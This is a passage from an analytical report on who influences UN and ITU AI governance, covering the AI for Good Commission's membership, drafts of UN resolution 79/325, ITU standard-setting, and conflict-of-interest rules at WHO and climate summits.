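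The Commission's leaders think its purpose is to mix governments and companies. Kagame said at the launch that the Commission's success would depend on public and private cooperation, according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). Benioff told Axios that it would bring together the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and "represent communities". The list includes the first three kinds of people. Elected leaders represent communities, but hardly anyone on the list works for a group that speaks for people AI has harmed.

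### The open letter

On 9 July 2026, the day after the Commission's first meeting, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) publicised the open letter to Bogdan-Martin about this gap. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) reported over 45 signatories. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* lists 37 organisations and 11 individuals, though two of the organisations, Amaranta and ONG Amaranta Chile, may be the same one.

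The signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists, and digital-rights groups from Latin America, Africa and Asia. They also include the Global Network Initiative, which human rights groups and technology companies founded together, so it is as unclear who counts as "civil society" among the signatories as it is on the Commission's side.

In the letter, the signatories object to the "apparent absence of meaningful" civil society and academic representation, wording that allows for the two non-profit members. Their main argument is that a commission made up almost entirely of governments, companies and international bodies is hard to reconcile with ITU's own history. ITU helps carry forward the World Summit on the Information Society, whose meetings in 2003 and 2005 established the idea that governments and companies can't settle internet policy by themselves.

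They asked ITU to add independent members from civil society and academia to the Commission and to set up a regular way for outside groups to inform its work. They also asked how the Commission relates to the Dialogue and the Panel. They requested a meeting, since many of them were in Geneva that week.

ITU doesn't appear to have replied in public, but it did change its website. On 30 June, before the launch, the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* described a body of leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". By 19 August, ITU had removed "civil society" from the description and added a promise that more commissioners would join and widen the range of "stakeholder perspectives". It may have removed the words because the letter had shown they were inaccurate, or for some unrelated reason. The promise might be a response to the letter,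 but ITU doesn't seem to have named any new commissioners by early December 2026.

### The Advisory Body and the Dialogue

The Commission's make-up was a choice, since the UN had recently assembled a very different group on the same subject. In October 2023 Guterres appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Most members were academics, officials or people from non-profit groups. Five worked for technology companies when they were appointed (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face). That is 13 per cent of the body, about a fifth of business's share of the Commission. Abeba Birhane, whose slides ITU's organisers later tried to change, was also a member.

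James Manyika of Google was one of the Advisory Body's two co-chairs. A headcount of members understates the influence of that role, because a chair usually has more say than an ordinary member over the agenda and the wording of a summary. The other co-chair was Carme Artigas, a Spanish government official, and nothing in the final report shows that Manyika steered it towards Google's interests. Manyika now sits on the Commission, which Benioff co-chairs.

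Put side by side, the available figures show business taking a larger share at the more exclusive levels of ITU's AI work.

| Group | Business share |
|---|---|
| UN Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024 | 13% |
| Summit attendees, 2024 | 28% |
| Summit main-stage speakers, 2025 | 45% |
| Commission's founding members, 2026 | 64% |

The figures come from different years and were categorized by different people, so the exact gaps don't mean much. The pattern exists partly because ITU sells stage time, and probably also because a famous chief executive draws an audience. Famous professors draw audiences too, but none sit on the Commission.

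It is harder to say who spoke at the Dialogue. The UN's attendance figures cover countries, organisations and people, but don't show how long each sector spoke. Five civil society coalitions together wrote Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praise the co-chairs for trying to include different groups, but complain that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part and that governments had little direct contact with other participants. They also asked the UN to confirm speakers explicitly and to announce any panel changes at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that some speakers had been unsure of their slots. They don't complain that companies dominated the discussion.

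The coalitions did not say that companies were more prominent than other participants at the Dialogue, though they had good reason to say so if they had seen it. Perhaps companies were no more prominent, or perhaps the coalitions wanted to stay on good terms with the co-chairs. The open letter to ITU, written the same week by some of the same groups, also thanked the co-chairs for including civil society. Critics therefore seem to distinguish between the Dialogue, which governments created, and the Commission, which ITU created.

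### How ITU writes a standard

ITU's study groups are standing committees that each cover a technical area. Engineers in these groups can help write the tests for the trustworthy AI that commissioners can call for. According to ITU, one group works on AI in smart cities, another works on AI tools for managing signals in phone networks, and a third keeps a roadmap of AI standards from ITU and other bodies.

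A standard usually starts as a written proposal from a member, often a company. The study group discusses it, and an editor, who may work for the company that proposed it, combines it with other members' suggestions. The group aims for consensus and seldom votes. ITU then has two routes to approval. A purely technical text goes online for a few weeks, when governments and company members can make final comments, and it becomes a standard if no one raises a serious objection. A text that affects regulation or policy takes a slower route, in which ITU consults all its member states and only they decide.

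Somebody must therefore judge whether a text is merely technical. A specification for the format of a face image looks technical, for example, but it can affect whom the police can search for. Most governments don't have an expert in every study group, so a standard that takes the fast route may pass without their noticing.

ITU's standards are voluntary, but world trade rules give them weight because members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country without its own experts may also find it easier to copy a UN standard than to write one.

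### Facial recognition in 2019

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. They had made every submission on surveillance technology in the previous three years, and ITU had approved about half of them. The newspaper noted that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, and that Chinese companies were selling surveillance systems in those regions.

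Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts went beyond technical matters. The drafts described uses, such as police monitoring of people in public places, that a parliament would normally debate first. A company that gets such a text approved benefits because its product already meets the standard and because buyers can treat the use as endorsed by the UN.

The count covers proposals at only one organisation. American and European companies take much of their standards work to other bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization and the engineering association IEEE, so a count there would look different. The number of proposals is also a poor guide to their importance, particularly as some local governments in China have paid companies for taking part in standards work. The Chinese companies' 100 per cent share reflects the absence of other companies as much as their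 own ambition.

### Tests for AI models

At the 2026 Summit, a group of participants launched an international initiative to build a system for testing foundation models around F.748.44, ITU's 2025 benchmarking standard. The initiative's backers describe the system as global public infrastructure. Stokel-Walker reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, leads this work.

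The choice and weighting of tests can decide which model looks best. Suppose a benchmark scores two models out of 100 on answering questions correctly and on refusing dangerous requests. Model A scores 90 and 60, and model B scores 80 and 95. If the two tests count equally, B wins by 87.5 to 75. If correct answers make up 80 per cent of the mark, A wins by 84 to 83, though nobody has falsified a result. Whoever sets the weights decides how much safety matters, and most people who see the ranking will never look at the weights.

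After the Dialogue, the five civil society coalitions demanded that benchmarks rest on international human rights law and not on "vendor-led metrics", according to Global Network Initiative. Writing such a benchmark would be difficult because it needs a measurable task, which human rights law doesn't supply. Campaign groups that want one would have to help design it.

The testing work also shows the limits of sorting participants into business and government. The Chinese academy is a public body but works closely with Chinese industry, and a count of company seats would leave it out. ITU launched two groups at the Summit to prepare for later standards. One, on AI in robots and other physical machines, has Chinese leaders and will next meet in Hangzhou. The other is the group on trust in AI agents, which ITU (2026) announced on 9 July. Its backers include companies and the French and South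 Korean governments. If a government and its companies want the same standard, it may not make much sense to ask which of them captured the committee.

### Presence, influence and empty chairs

Companies and some officials reply to these counts that participants don't always get what they want, and they have a point. Sponsors of the Summit compete with one another, and half of the Chinese surveillance proposals had not been approved when the *Financial Times* reported on them. The Commission plans to meet once a year, so a commissioner may have less effect on policy than a junior engineer who attends every session of a study group.

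But the reply leaves out agenda-setting power. With 28 of the 44 seats, business can make a discussion of limits on its products unlikely without outvoting anyone. The Commission's website lists trust, access and impact as its focus areas. Under trust, it proposes to examine the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI while allowing innovation. That wording could cover either regulation or leaving the matter to companies. A commission with more regulators and campaigners might have used the same wording, but it would probably have spent its meeting discussing a different part of it.

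Companies can also lose influence by staying away. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU's study group on security and works for the American chip company Broadcom, complained at the Summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. Companies in China, he said, "have planned it, they have organized themselves". By his account, American and European companies lost influence in ITU's work mainly because they stopped sending people, which no rule about corporate seats would have prevented.

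Campaign groups face a harder version of the choice, as small farmers' groups did at the Food Systems Summit. *Not AI for Good* describes an online event that Access Now held a week after the AI Summit, with Birhane and an ambassador from Luxembourg among the speakers. Birhane could show any slide she liked there, but far fewer officials would have seen it than at Palexpo, where she had to fight to keep one.

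Most groups have no choice about attending because they can't afford it. Standards work can take years of meetings. A company can charge an engineer's time and travel to the product that will benefit, but a charity has no such product. Visas are another barrier, and the coalitions asked the UN to help participants from poorer countries get them. A study group's attendance list doesn't show whether an absent group refused to come, couldn't pay, or never heard about the meeting.

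ITU's standards work could provide much better evidence than attendance lists, because members submit written proposals under their own names. A researcher with the full file could trace a clause from one company's proposal to the final standard and see who objected. ITU restricts most of these files to its members, so the public learned about the surveillance proposals from a leak.

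## What changed between drafts of UN texts on AI

The successive drafts of resolution 79/325, which created the Dialogue and the Panel, are public, unlike ITU's standards proposals. Anyone can compare two drafts, find a clause that changed, and look for somebody who had asked for the change. Outsiders have no better evidence of who influenced a text, but they can easily read too much into it.

### How to read a series of drafts

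Governments did most of the bargaining in private. The timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists a dozen rounds of talks between January and June 2025, but only two sessions for companies, campaigners and academics. The drafts don't show who proposed a phrase or what another government got for accepting it. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks and circulated each version, but they needed wording that all 193 member states would accept. Several states may have wanted the same words for different reasons.

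A change can also match a lobbyist's request without the lobbyist having caused it. In April 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), which represents technology companies, sent line edits to the first full draft. It wanted the Panel to promote scientific understanding and to build on existing research. Both ideas are in the final resolution, but governments had already agreed on almost the same wording in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) had also repeated that wording weeks before CCIA sent its edits.

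CCIA's more original requests failed. It asked for the Panel's committees to be "multistakeholder" and for the Dialogue to promote "cross-border access to AI services". The resolution doesn't use "multistakeholder" to describe the Panel, and it doesn't mention cross-border access.

### Disclosure and the two-member limit

The February elements paper called for impartial experts but had no rule on disclosing interests and no limit on how many could come from one place. The zero draft, the first full text, followed on 19 March and proposed an expert committee of 20 and an advisory committee of 40. Later drafts replaced both with a single Panel of 40.

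The disclosure rule and the membership limit then changed as follows.

| Version (2025) | Disclosure of interests | Limit on members |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Candidates "shall provide full disclosure" when nominated | None, but regions share the advisory seats equally |
| Revision 2, 4 June | "Encourages" disclosure of "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest", when nominated and while serving | None |
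| Revision 3, 24 June | "Requires" disclosure of "all conflicts of interest", when nominated and while serving | Two "of the same nationality" |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in revision 3 | Two "of the same affiliation" |
| Final text, 26 August | "Requires" disclosure of "all conflicts of interest", when nominated and while serving | Two "of the same nationality or affiliation" |

The second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* made disclosure voluntary, but widened what candidates should disclose and extended disclosure to a member's whole term. The third revision made disclosure compulsory again and dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". A perceived conflict is one that an outsider could reasonably suspect even if it has no effect, as when a scientist's former student runs a company's AI laboratory. Some governments may have accepted narrower disclosure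 in exchange for making it compulsory, although that is only a guess from the wording. Dropping the words may also have little effect, because the rule still covers interests that "may affect impartiality".

The membership limit first applied to nationality. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) described it as one of several sharper rules on representation and independence, along with a ban on UN employees. The fourth revision of the draft replaced nationality with affiliation, and the final text has both. The nationality rule stops the United States and China from filling the Panel with their own experts. Only the affiliation rule could keep out a company's staff, but it treats companies and universities alike and doesn't limit an industry's total seats. Twenty companies could fill all 40 seats with two employees each, provided that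 no more than two shared a nationality.

Governments settled the combined rule in the last few weeks. On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out revision 4 as the final draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text goes forward unless a government objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision followed on 1 August, so at least one government presumably objected. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no country had to put its position on record.

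### What companies, campaigners and academics had asked for

Business did not publicly oppose disclosure. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) commented on the zero draft paragraph by paragraph and welcomed the rule as a way to ensure impartial work. CCIA proposed no change to the clause. Neither group publicly asked for the weaker verb in revision 2, and the pressure for it may have come from governments that didn't want to burden their own nominees.

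Both groups cared more about who could sit on the Panel. ICC argued that private-sector scientists should be eligible because many advances in AI come from companies, and CCIA called industry representatives "essential". The final text neither guarantees people from industry a seat nor bars them. The zero draft had not barred them either, so business only needed to prevent a change. Comparing drafts is a poor way to detect that kind of success, because a clause that nobody added doesn't appear in any draft.

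*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended barring from the expert committee anyone whom a company or government currently employed or paid substantial consulting fees. Former employees could still apply. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would also have their own advisory council. Under the rules on EUR-Lex, experts on the European Union's AI scientific panel should similarly be independent of any AI provider. No version of the UN text in the table adopted such a bar.

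Campaigners did better on disclosure. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven civil society organisations and three individual experts asked for safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance". They wanted disclosure to be an ongoing duty as well as a condition of nomination. The zero draft had no ongoing duty, but by revision 2 the duty covered a member's whole term. This is the most convincing match between a submission and the text, because the request was specific and came before the change. It doesn't prove that the submission caused the change, since other scientific bodies already had such rules and negotiators could have copied one of them.

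The zero draft had put the first Dialogue in New York in September 2025. The same letter asked for a safer and more inclusive venue, such as Geneva, because campaigners from developing countries faced risks in the United States. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), an account from a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, the next draft moved the first Dialogue to 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good Summit. The change at least partly met a request from groups that distrust the Summit's sponsors, though the groups had not asked for the two events to be held together. Someone who read only the final text might suspect that the sponsors had arranged the move.

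### Independence from companies and from governments

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* is a rare inside account of UN negotiations on AI by Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries. According to Oweke, governments widely agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies but disagreed about its independence from governments. Developing countries wanted states to have some say in the Panel's administration and more influence over nominations, while rich countries strongly opposed any such role for states.

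Revision 1 would have had a committee of 20 choose the members, with half the committee put forward by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General. Revision 2 dropped the committee and had the Secretary-General recommend a list for the General Assembly to appoint. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the campaign group Global Partners Digital, called this a "clear regression" towards control by states. But the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, refused to support the same draft, partly because the bloc wanted states to have the leading role.

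The wording on nominations kept changing. Revisions 2 and 3 gave "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states or others. Revision 4 dropped the phrase, and the final text restored it only for candidates nominated by states. Governments were therefore still bargaining over their own influence in the final weeks, when they also added the affiliation limit. The substance of the disclosure rule did not change after revision 3.

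Oweke describes UN agencies lobbying governments for positions that would strengthen their own mandates at the expense of other agencies. The zero draft named ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office to support the Panel and the Dialogue. Revision 2 removed all three names. Oweke says governments wanted to draw on the wider UN system and limit its role to administrative help.

There was agreement that companies should not control the Panel, but the resulting rule was fairly mild. Oweke counts four of the Panel's 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and doubts that governments can shield the experts from those companies' influence. The Oxford proposal by Morse and colleagues would have barred all four from the main committee. Governments also failed to agree on detailed working methods, so they left the Panel to write its own.

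### When companies and their critics want the same thing

One of the biggest changes was in what governments would negotiate. Revision 1 proposed a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt, and revision 3 proposed a separate resolution instead. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), revision 4 returned to a declaration, which governments would draw up through "intergovernmental negotiations". In the final text, the General Assembly asked only for "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on "common understandings".

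This suited business, since the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) had supported non-binding outcomes to keep the Dialogue from getting drawn into "negotiations over wording of text". A researcher who read only ICC's submission could easily conclude that companies had weakened the resolution.

But the ARTICLE 19 letter had also objected to governments using the Dialogue to regulate AI through negotiated outcomes, and Global Partners Digital repeated the point in June. Campaigners feared that a text written by governments alone would shut them out and might legitimise repression, while companies had reason to fear new obligations. Some governments probably disliked the idea too. The drafts show a retreat from negotiation, but not whose objections influenced it.

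### The Global Digital Compact and market power

The Global Digital Compact also went through several drafts. Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported that an April 2024 draft would have given the UN a central role in governing AI, and that the United States circulated a paper opposing this. American technology companies may have been pleased, but the clearest public evidence of pressure on the AI section points to the US government.

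The adopted text calls on technology companies to respect human rights, assess how their products affect those rights, and develop industry accountability frameworks with governments. "Calls on" is weak wording, since a company that ignores it breaks no rule. One of the general principles recognises that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power, but the section on AI has no equivalent.

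McNeil (2026) notes in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's Advisory Body on AI had warned about a few companies controlling AI, but that such concerns were "largely absent" from the adopted Global Digital Compact. The Advisory Body's own final report gave concentrated power less prominence than its first draft had, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deficits, Gaps and Compromises in the UN’s Governing AI for Humanity*.

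Several members of the Advisory Body worked for technology companies, so corporate influence may explain the changes. Another possible explanation is that the whole group had to agree on one report, and groups usually cut blunt passages first to reach agreement.

### Adoption and private investment since 2019

McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, studied the language of UN texts on AI governance from 2019 onward. McNeil found that the texts consistently frame AI as something countries need to adopt in order to develop, with the help of private investment, cross-border data flows and training. They discuss how more countries can join the AI economy and manage its risks, but seldom whether a country should adopt AI at all. McNeil argues that this framing strengthens poor countries' dependence on the companies that already own the infrastructure.

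Reading many texts from several years can reveal an assumption that comparing drafts would miss, because a phrase that everyone accepts from the start never changes. But a frame's consistency across texts isn't evidence of who introduced it. McNeil's slides on a related project about the OECD's AI principles, *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, list ways in which companies steer agendas, including seats on expert groups, submissions to consultations and public-private partnerships. Companies could plausibly use the same routes at the UN, but the list isn't evidence that they did so to create this frame.

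In revision 2 of the draft of resolution 79/325, one of the Dialogue's topics was "capacity gaps". On 17 June, Global Partners Digital reported that the Group of 77 and China couldn't accept the draft and wanted more support for developing countries. A week later, revision 3 expanded this topic into a long clause about access to AI applications, computing capacity and skills in developing countries. Companies that sell AI have good reason to support the clause, but the timing suggests that it came from the governments that expect to be their customers.

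The Panel's July 2026 report is a harder test for McNeil's argument because it discusses concentration openly. It describes computing power, data and engineering talent as concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries". The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) highlighted the report's finding that two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind leading AI systems. The Panel also warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI "while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards. According to eTrade for all, Bengio said at the launch that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate how AI develops.

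McNeil gives the Panel credit for this but argues that its remedies still follow the old approach. The Panel's report discusses attracting private investment and setting up a Global AI Fund that the UN would help run. If technology companies supply the fund with computing time, models and training, poor countries will have more AI but will still depend on the same suppliers.

The Panel can discuss a fund, so it could also set out the evidence on competition law or public ownership of data centres without recommending either. Its first full report, due in 2027, would be a reasonable place to do so. The Panel could reply that governments have forbidden it to prescribe policy, but that would only explain why it does not call for breaking up companies or sharing out their computing power. McNeil's finding therefore holds better for remedies than for diagnosis.

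### The co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue

The co-chairs of the 2026 Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, listed four "areas of emerging convergence" in their summary, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The table below compares these areas with the business statement AfICTA published on 6 July and the list Global Network Initiative published on 31 July of points that five civil society coalitions wanted in the summary.

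| Subject | Business | Civil society coalitions | Co-chairs' areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and skills | Public investment and partnerships with companies | Help for countries to build and govern their own data and systems | "Sustained investment", partnerships and capacity building |
| Human rights | Not mentioned | International human rights law as the basis for all rules | Respect for rights throughout AI's life cycle, especially children's |
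| Rules and standards | Flexible rules, "market-driven standards" | Mandatory impact assessments, benchmarks based on human rights law | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| Limits on use | None | Bans or moratoria on some uses, such as mass biometric surveillance | None |
| Companies' liability | None | Rules that trace harm to design choices and divide responsibility | None |

Business got more of what it had asked for, but mostly where developing countries wanted the same thing. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and emphasizes countries' ability to shape and govern AI as well as use it. The four areas don't repeat the phrase "market-driven standards", but they include human rights, which the business statement left out and governments had disagreed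 on.

The format probably explains much of the result. An area of convergence is by definition something that few participants opposed. Hardly anyone opposes training and investment, but some governments that use certain kinds of AI, and some companies that sell them, oppose banning them. A list of areas of convergence will therefore tend to leave out limits on AI, even if no company lobbies the co-chairs.

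Campaigners' many submissions didn't help them much. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that civil society sent the largest share of written submissions, and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. They praise the co-chairs for consulting widely, but criticize the Dialogue for treating more access to AI as plainly desirable and seldom identifying which companies or governments were responsible for harm.

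Before the Dialogue, two coalitions of groups from developing countries said that a few American and Chinese corporations controlled over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The co-chairs wrote of "persistent divides" in computing power. Both describe an unequal distribution, but the co-chairs' wording suggests that poor countries need more computers, while the coalitions' wording suggests that somebody should limit the owners. Companies that sell computing power can support providing more computers but would lose from limits on the owners.

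The co-chairs' wording will carry over to New York because the resolution tells the next co-chairs to take the earlier summaries into account in their talks with governments.

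## Which safeguards worked and which the AI forums have

The General Assembly gave the Panel two safeguards. Members must disclose their interests, and no more than two may come from one organisation. Other UN bodies have tried to limit corporate influence for much longer. They have excluded an industry, screened companies and their gifts, asked participants who pays them, and given businesses and campaigners separate representation.

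### Shutting out the tobacco industry

Article 5.3 of WHO's tobacco treaty is the strictest of these rules. It requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Governments agreed on it three years after Zeltner's committee described how tobacco companies had tried to weaken WHO's work. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to hold those meetings openly, and to refuse partnerships with the industry.

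Each government applies the rule at home, so results vary widely. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) ranked 100 countries using scores from campaign groups, which answered a standard set of questions from public information. Higher scores mean more interference. Brunei scored lowest, at 14, and the Dominican Republic highest, at 98. Of the 90 countries also in the previous edition, 46 had worse scores, 34 had better scores and 10 had the same score.

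Most countries reported that tobacco companies have no seat where officials develop tobacco policy, which is what the rule most directly forbids, so the worsening scores don't prove that the rule failed. The companies went to parliaments and other ministries instead. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed a three-year delay to plain cigarette packs and copied lobbyists' arguments into the bill's explanatory notes. Uganda has written Article 5.3 into its own law, but a parliamentary finance committee still invited British American Tobacco's local subsidiary to comment on tobacco taxes. Malaysia's deputy health minister admitted that the industry had successfully lobbied against a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2007 onwards.

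The three countries with the worst scores, the Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States, never joined the treaty. Joining may improve a country's score, but it is equally possible that governments with a large tobacco industry both score badly and have more reason to stay out. Philip Morris International, for example, runs its business from Switzerland. Japan did join, and its score of 86 is nearly as bad. Its government owns about a third of Japan Tobacco.

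A change of government can also undo the protection. New Zealand fell from second place in the index in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, mainly because it repealed its smoke-free generation law, according to RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025). The fall also shows a weakness of the index, which scores some of what governments decided as well as how they dealt with companies. The scorers campaign against tobacco, and a government that publishes its meetings gives them more to count.

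Health ministries lose very little by excluding cigarette companies, because they don't need the companies' help to know that smoking kills. It is harder to get finance ministers and members of parliament to follow the rule, which they see as the health ministry's business. Only 14 of the 100 countries have a register of lobbyists, so in most of them outsiders would struggle to find out who had met whom.

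### Screening companies and their money

WHO deals with many companies, including drug makers whose knowledge it needs, so it can't exclude them altogether. In 2016 governments adopted the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors*, which covers companies, charities, foundations and universities. WHO still uses it to review its dealings with outside bodies.

Before working with a company, WHO checks who owns it, what it does and what it wants in return. WHO staff then assess the risks of the proposal, and a manager decides whether to accept, change or refuse it. WHO refuses all dealings with the tobacco and arms industries and must take "particular caution" with other companies whose business harms health.

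WHO's rules on company money depend on what the money is for. Companies may not pay for normative work, meaning WHO's policies, norms and standards. If a company that sells diagnostic software offered $500,000 to help write a guideline on using AI in hospitals, WHO would have to refuse. WHO may accept the same money towards the general costs of a conference, but it must name the company in its accounts, and the company may not use the gift in its advertising or receive any privilege in return.

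Several other WHO rules would greatly change the AI for Good Summit if ITU adopted them. WHO allows no commercial exhibitions at its meetings, and companies may not pay for its receptions. It may not let a programme become dependent on private money. Companies may attend a meeting to exchange information but "never for the formulation of advice", and they may not lend WHO their staff. Business associations and state-owned firms that act like private ones count as companies.

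Under these rules, ITU could not sell floor space, a gala dinner or a seat at a lunch with UN leaders. China Mobile would have to follow the same rules as Microsoft, and the GSMA would not count as a neutral association. The Summit probably could not continue in its present form, since it is partly a trade fair. A smaller conference could still accept company money for its general costs.

An official evaluation in 2019 found that WHO was applying its own framework for engaging with non-state actors in an "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic manner". The evaluators blamed too little money, no overall plan and a perception that senior managers had not backed the framework at first. *Engagement with NSAs*, notes by the People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, quotes the evaluation.

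*Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes* (Leung and Casswell, 2021) examines how WHO consulted outside groups on alcohol policy. Submissions to its online consultations rose from 189 in 2019 to 251 in 2020, and those from groups with known links to the alcohol industry rose from 43 to 63. WHO asked about funding from the alcohol industry but not the tobacco industry. As a result, 21 of the 2020 submissions came from think tanks in the Atlas Network, which British American Tobacco had recently funded.

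WHO also met alcohol companies online in 2021 and published the agenda, but no minutes or list of participants. Leung and Casswell found no alcohol companies among the 218 profiles in WHO's public register of outside bodies, because the register covered only groups with a formal status at WHO. They worked only from public documents, so they may have missed any checks that WHO didn't publish.

Some of the evidence for tobacco links is fairly indirect. It includes membership of trade associations to which the brewer AB InBev belongs, because the parent company of Philip Morris USA owned a tenth of AB InBev's shares. An AI forum that used such a broad test could connect almost anybody to Microsoft or Google through a shareholding, a grant or a cloud contract.

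Scrutiny did improve WHO's procedures. In 2018, WHO staff proposed meeting the alcohol industry every six months, but settled for once a year after 12 governments objected. By July 2021, WHO was asking all participants in its next alcohol consultation about links to tobacco and arms companies. But nobody seems to have compared WHO's standards from before and after 2016 to see whether they became less friendly to industry.

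A screening rule also covers only the bodies that governments apply it to. According to WHO's manual for staff, the framework doesn't govern meetings of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which WHO and the FAO run together to set food standards. Food companies have a strong interest in those standards. A screening rule for the AI for Good Summit would have the same gap if it left out ITU's study groups.

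*Towards Preventing and Managing Conflict of Interest in Nutrition Policy* describes the negotiations over WHO's framework as the most protracted and quarrelsome part of the organization's recent reforms. Governments can also use the framework against campaigners. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Executive Board Adopted New Efficiency Measures* reports that Egypt, speaking for the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, cited it in 2026 against five groups, including the International Planned Parenthood Federation. Most of the five work on reproductive health. Governments might use similar rules in an AI forum against digital-rights groups.

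Critics also disagree about whether the framework is too weak by design. *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest* (Rodwin, 2020) is a commentary on related WHO guidance for governments. Rodwin objects that WHO defines a conflict of interest more loosely than lawyers do. The guidance suggests that a government may work with a company if the benefits outweigh the risks, without a separate check for conflicts. For example, an official could accept a soft drinks company's grant because it funds a valuable school sports programme, and never ask whether the company has a stake in the sugar tax that the same ministry is drafting.

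WHO's shortage of money is the hardest test of its rules. In its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026), the NCD Alliance, a campaign network on diseases such as cancer and diabetes, welcomed WHO's progress but expressed concern about the growing number of proposals involving companies. It asked governments to extend the tobacco ban to the alcohol, unhealthy food, breast-milk substitute and fossil fuel industries.

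### Disclosure at the climate summits

At the UN's climate conferences, governments rely mainly on disclosure. Participants must state whom they represent. For the 2025 summit in Belém, UN Climate Change also invited participants from outside government to say who was paying for them to attend and to declare that their aims matched those of the climate treaties (*Changes to the registration system and process*).

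Both requests were optional, though The Independent reported that the new rules required disclosure from participants. Neither request applied to people on government badges. Campaigners counted 164 fossil fuel lobbyists who came to Belém on those badges, about a tenth of all the lobbyists they found, according to allAfrica's *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Flood COP30 Climate Talks in Brazil*.

Disclosure did not keep fossil fuel lobbyists away from the COP30 summit in Belém. Downie (2025), in *Brazil is trying to stop fossil fuel interests derailing COP30*, reports that their number fell only slightly from the year before. Because the summit was smaller, they made up a larger share of attendees than ever before.

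Transparency International welcomed the new requests but argued that they were limited by being voluntary. In *Transparency concerns at COP30*, it found that the affiliations of more than half of the delegates at the Belém summit were still unclear. Its figure for national delegations in Antalya a year later was 42 per cent, which may be a small improvement, but the two counts may use different definitions.

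Some governments also have reasons to avoid fuller disclosure. Brazil promoted the new disclosure requests as host of the 2025 UN climate summit, but Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* lists it among the countries with the most overflow delegates at the previous summit, where disclosure was also lacking.

In the shirking condition, disclosure raises *p*, the chance that somebody notices, but doesn't change *F*, the penalty. Somebody else, usually a campaigner or a journalist, has to impose it.

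Asking participants to disclose who funds them would take little effort. A registration form needs one more question, and a company that sends ten people to a summit already knows who is paying for them. Disclosure may be riskier for small campaign groups, because naming a donor can put the group in danger at home. A rule could let those groups give the information in confidence.

### Disclosure by scientific experts

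Scientific advisers face stricter rules than conference delegates because their judgements carry more authority. Tucker and colleagues compare how three bodies handle their experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, publishes them in a searchable database. WHO discloses its experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

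The European agency's system lets outsiders check experts' interests themselves. A reporter who suspects that an expert on a heart drug once worked for its maker can look up the expert's form. Under the climate panel's system, the reporter has to trust the committee. But experts may disclose more to a committee in confidence, such as a spouse's job or a small shareholding, than they would on a public website.

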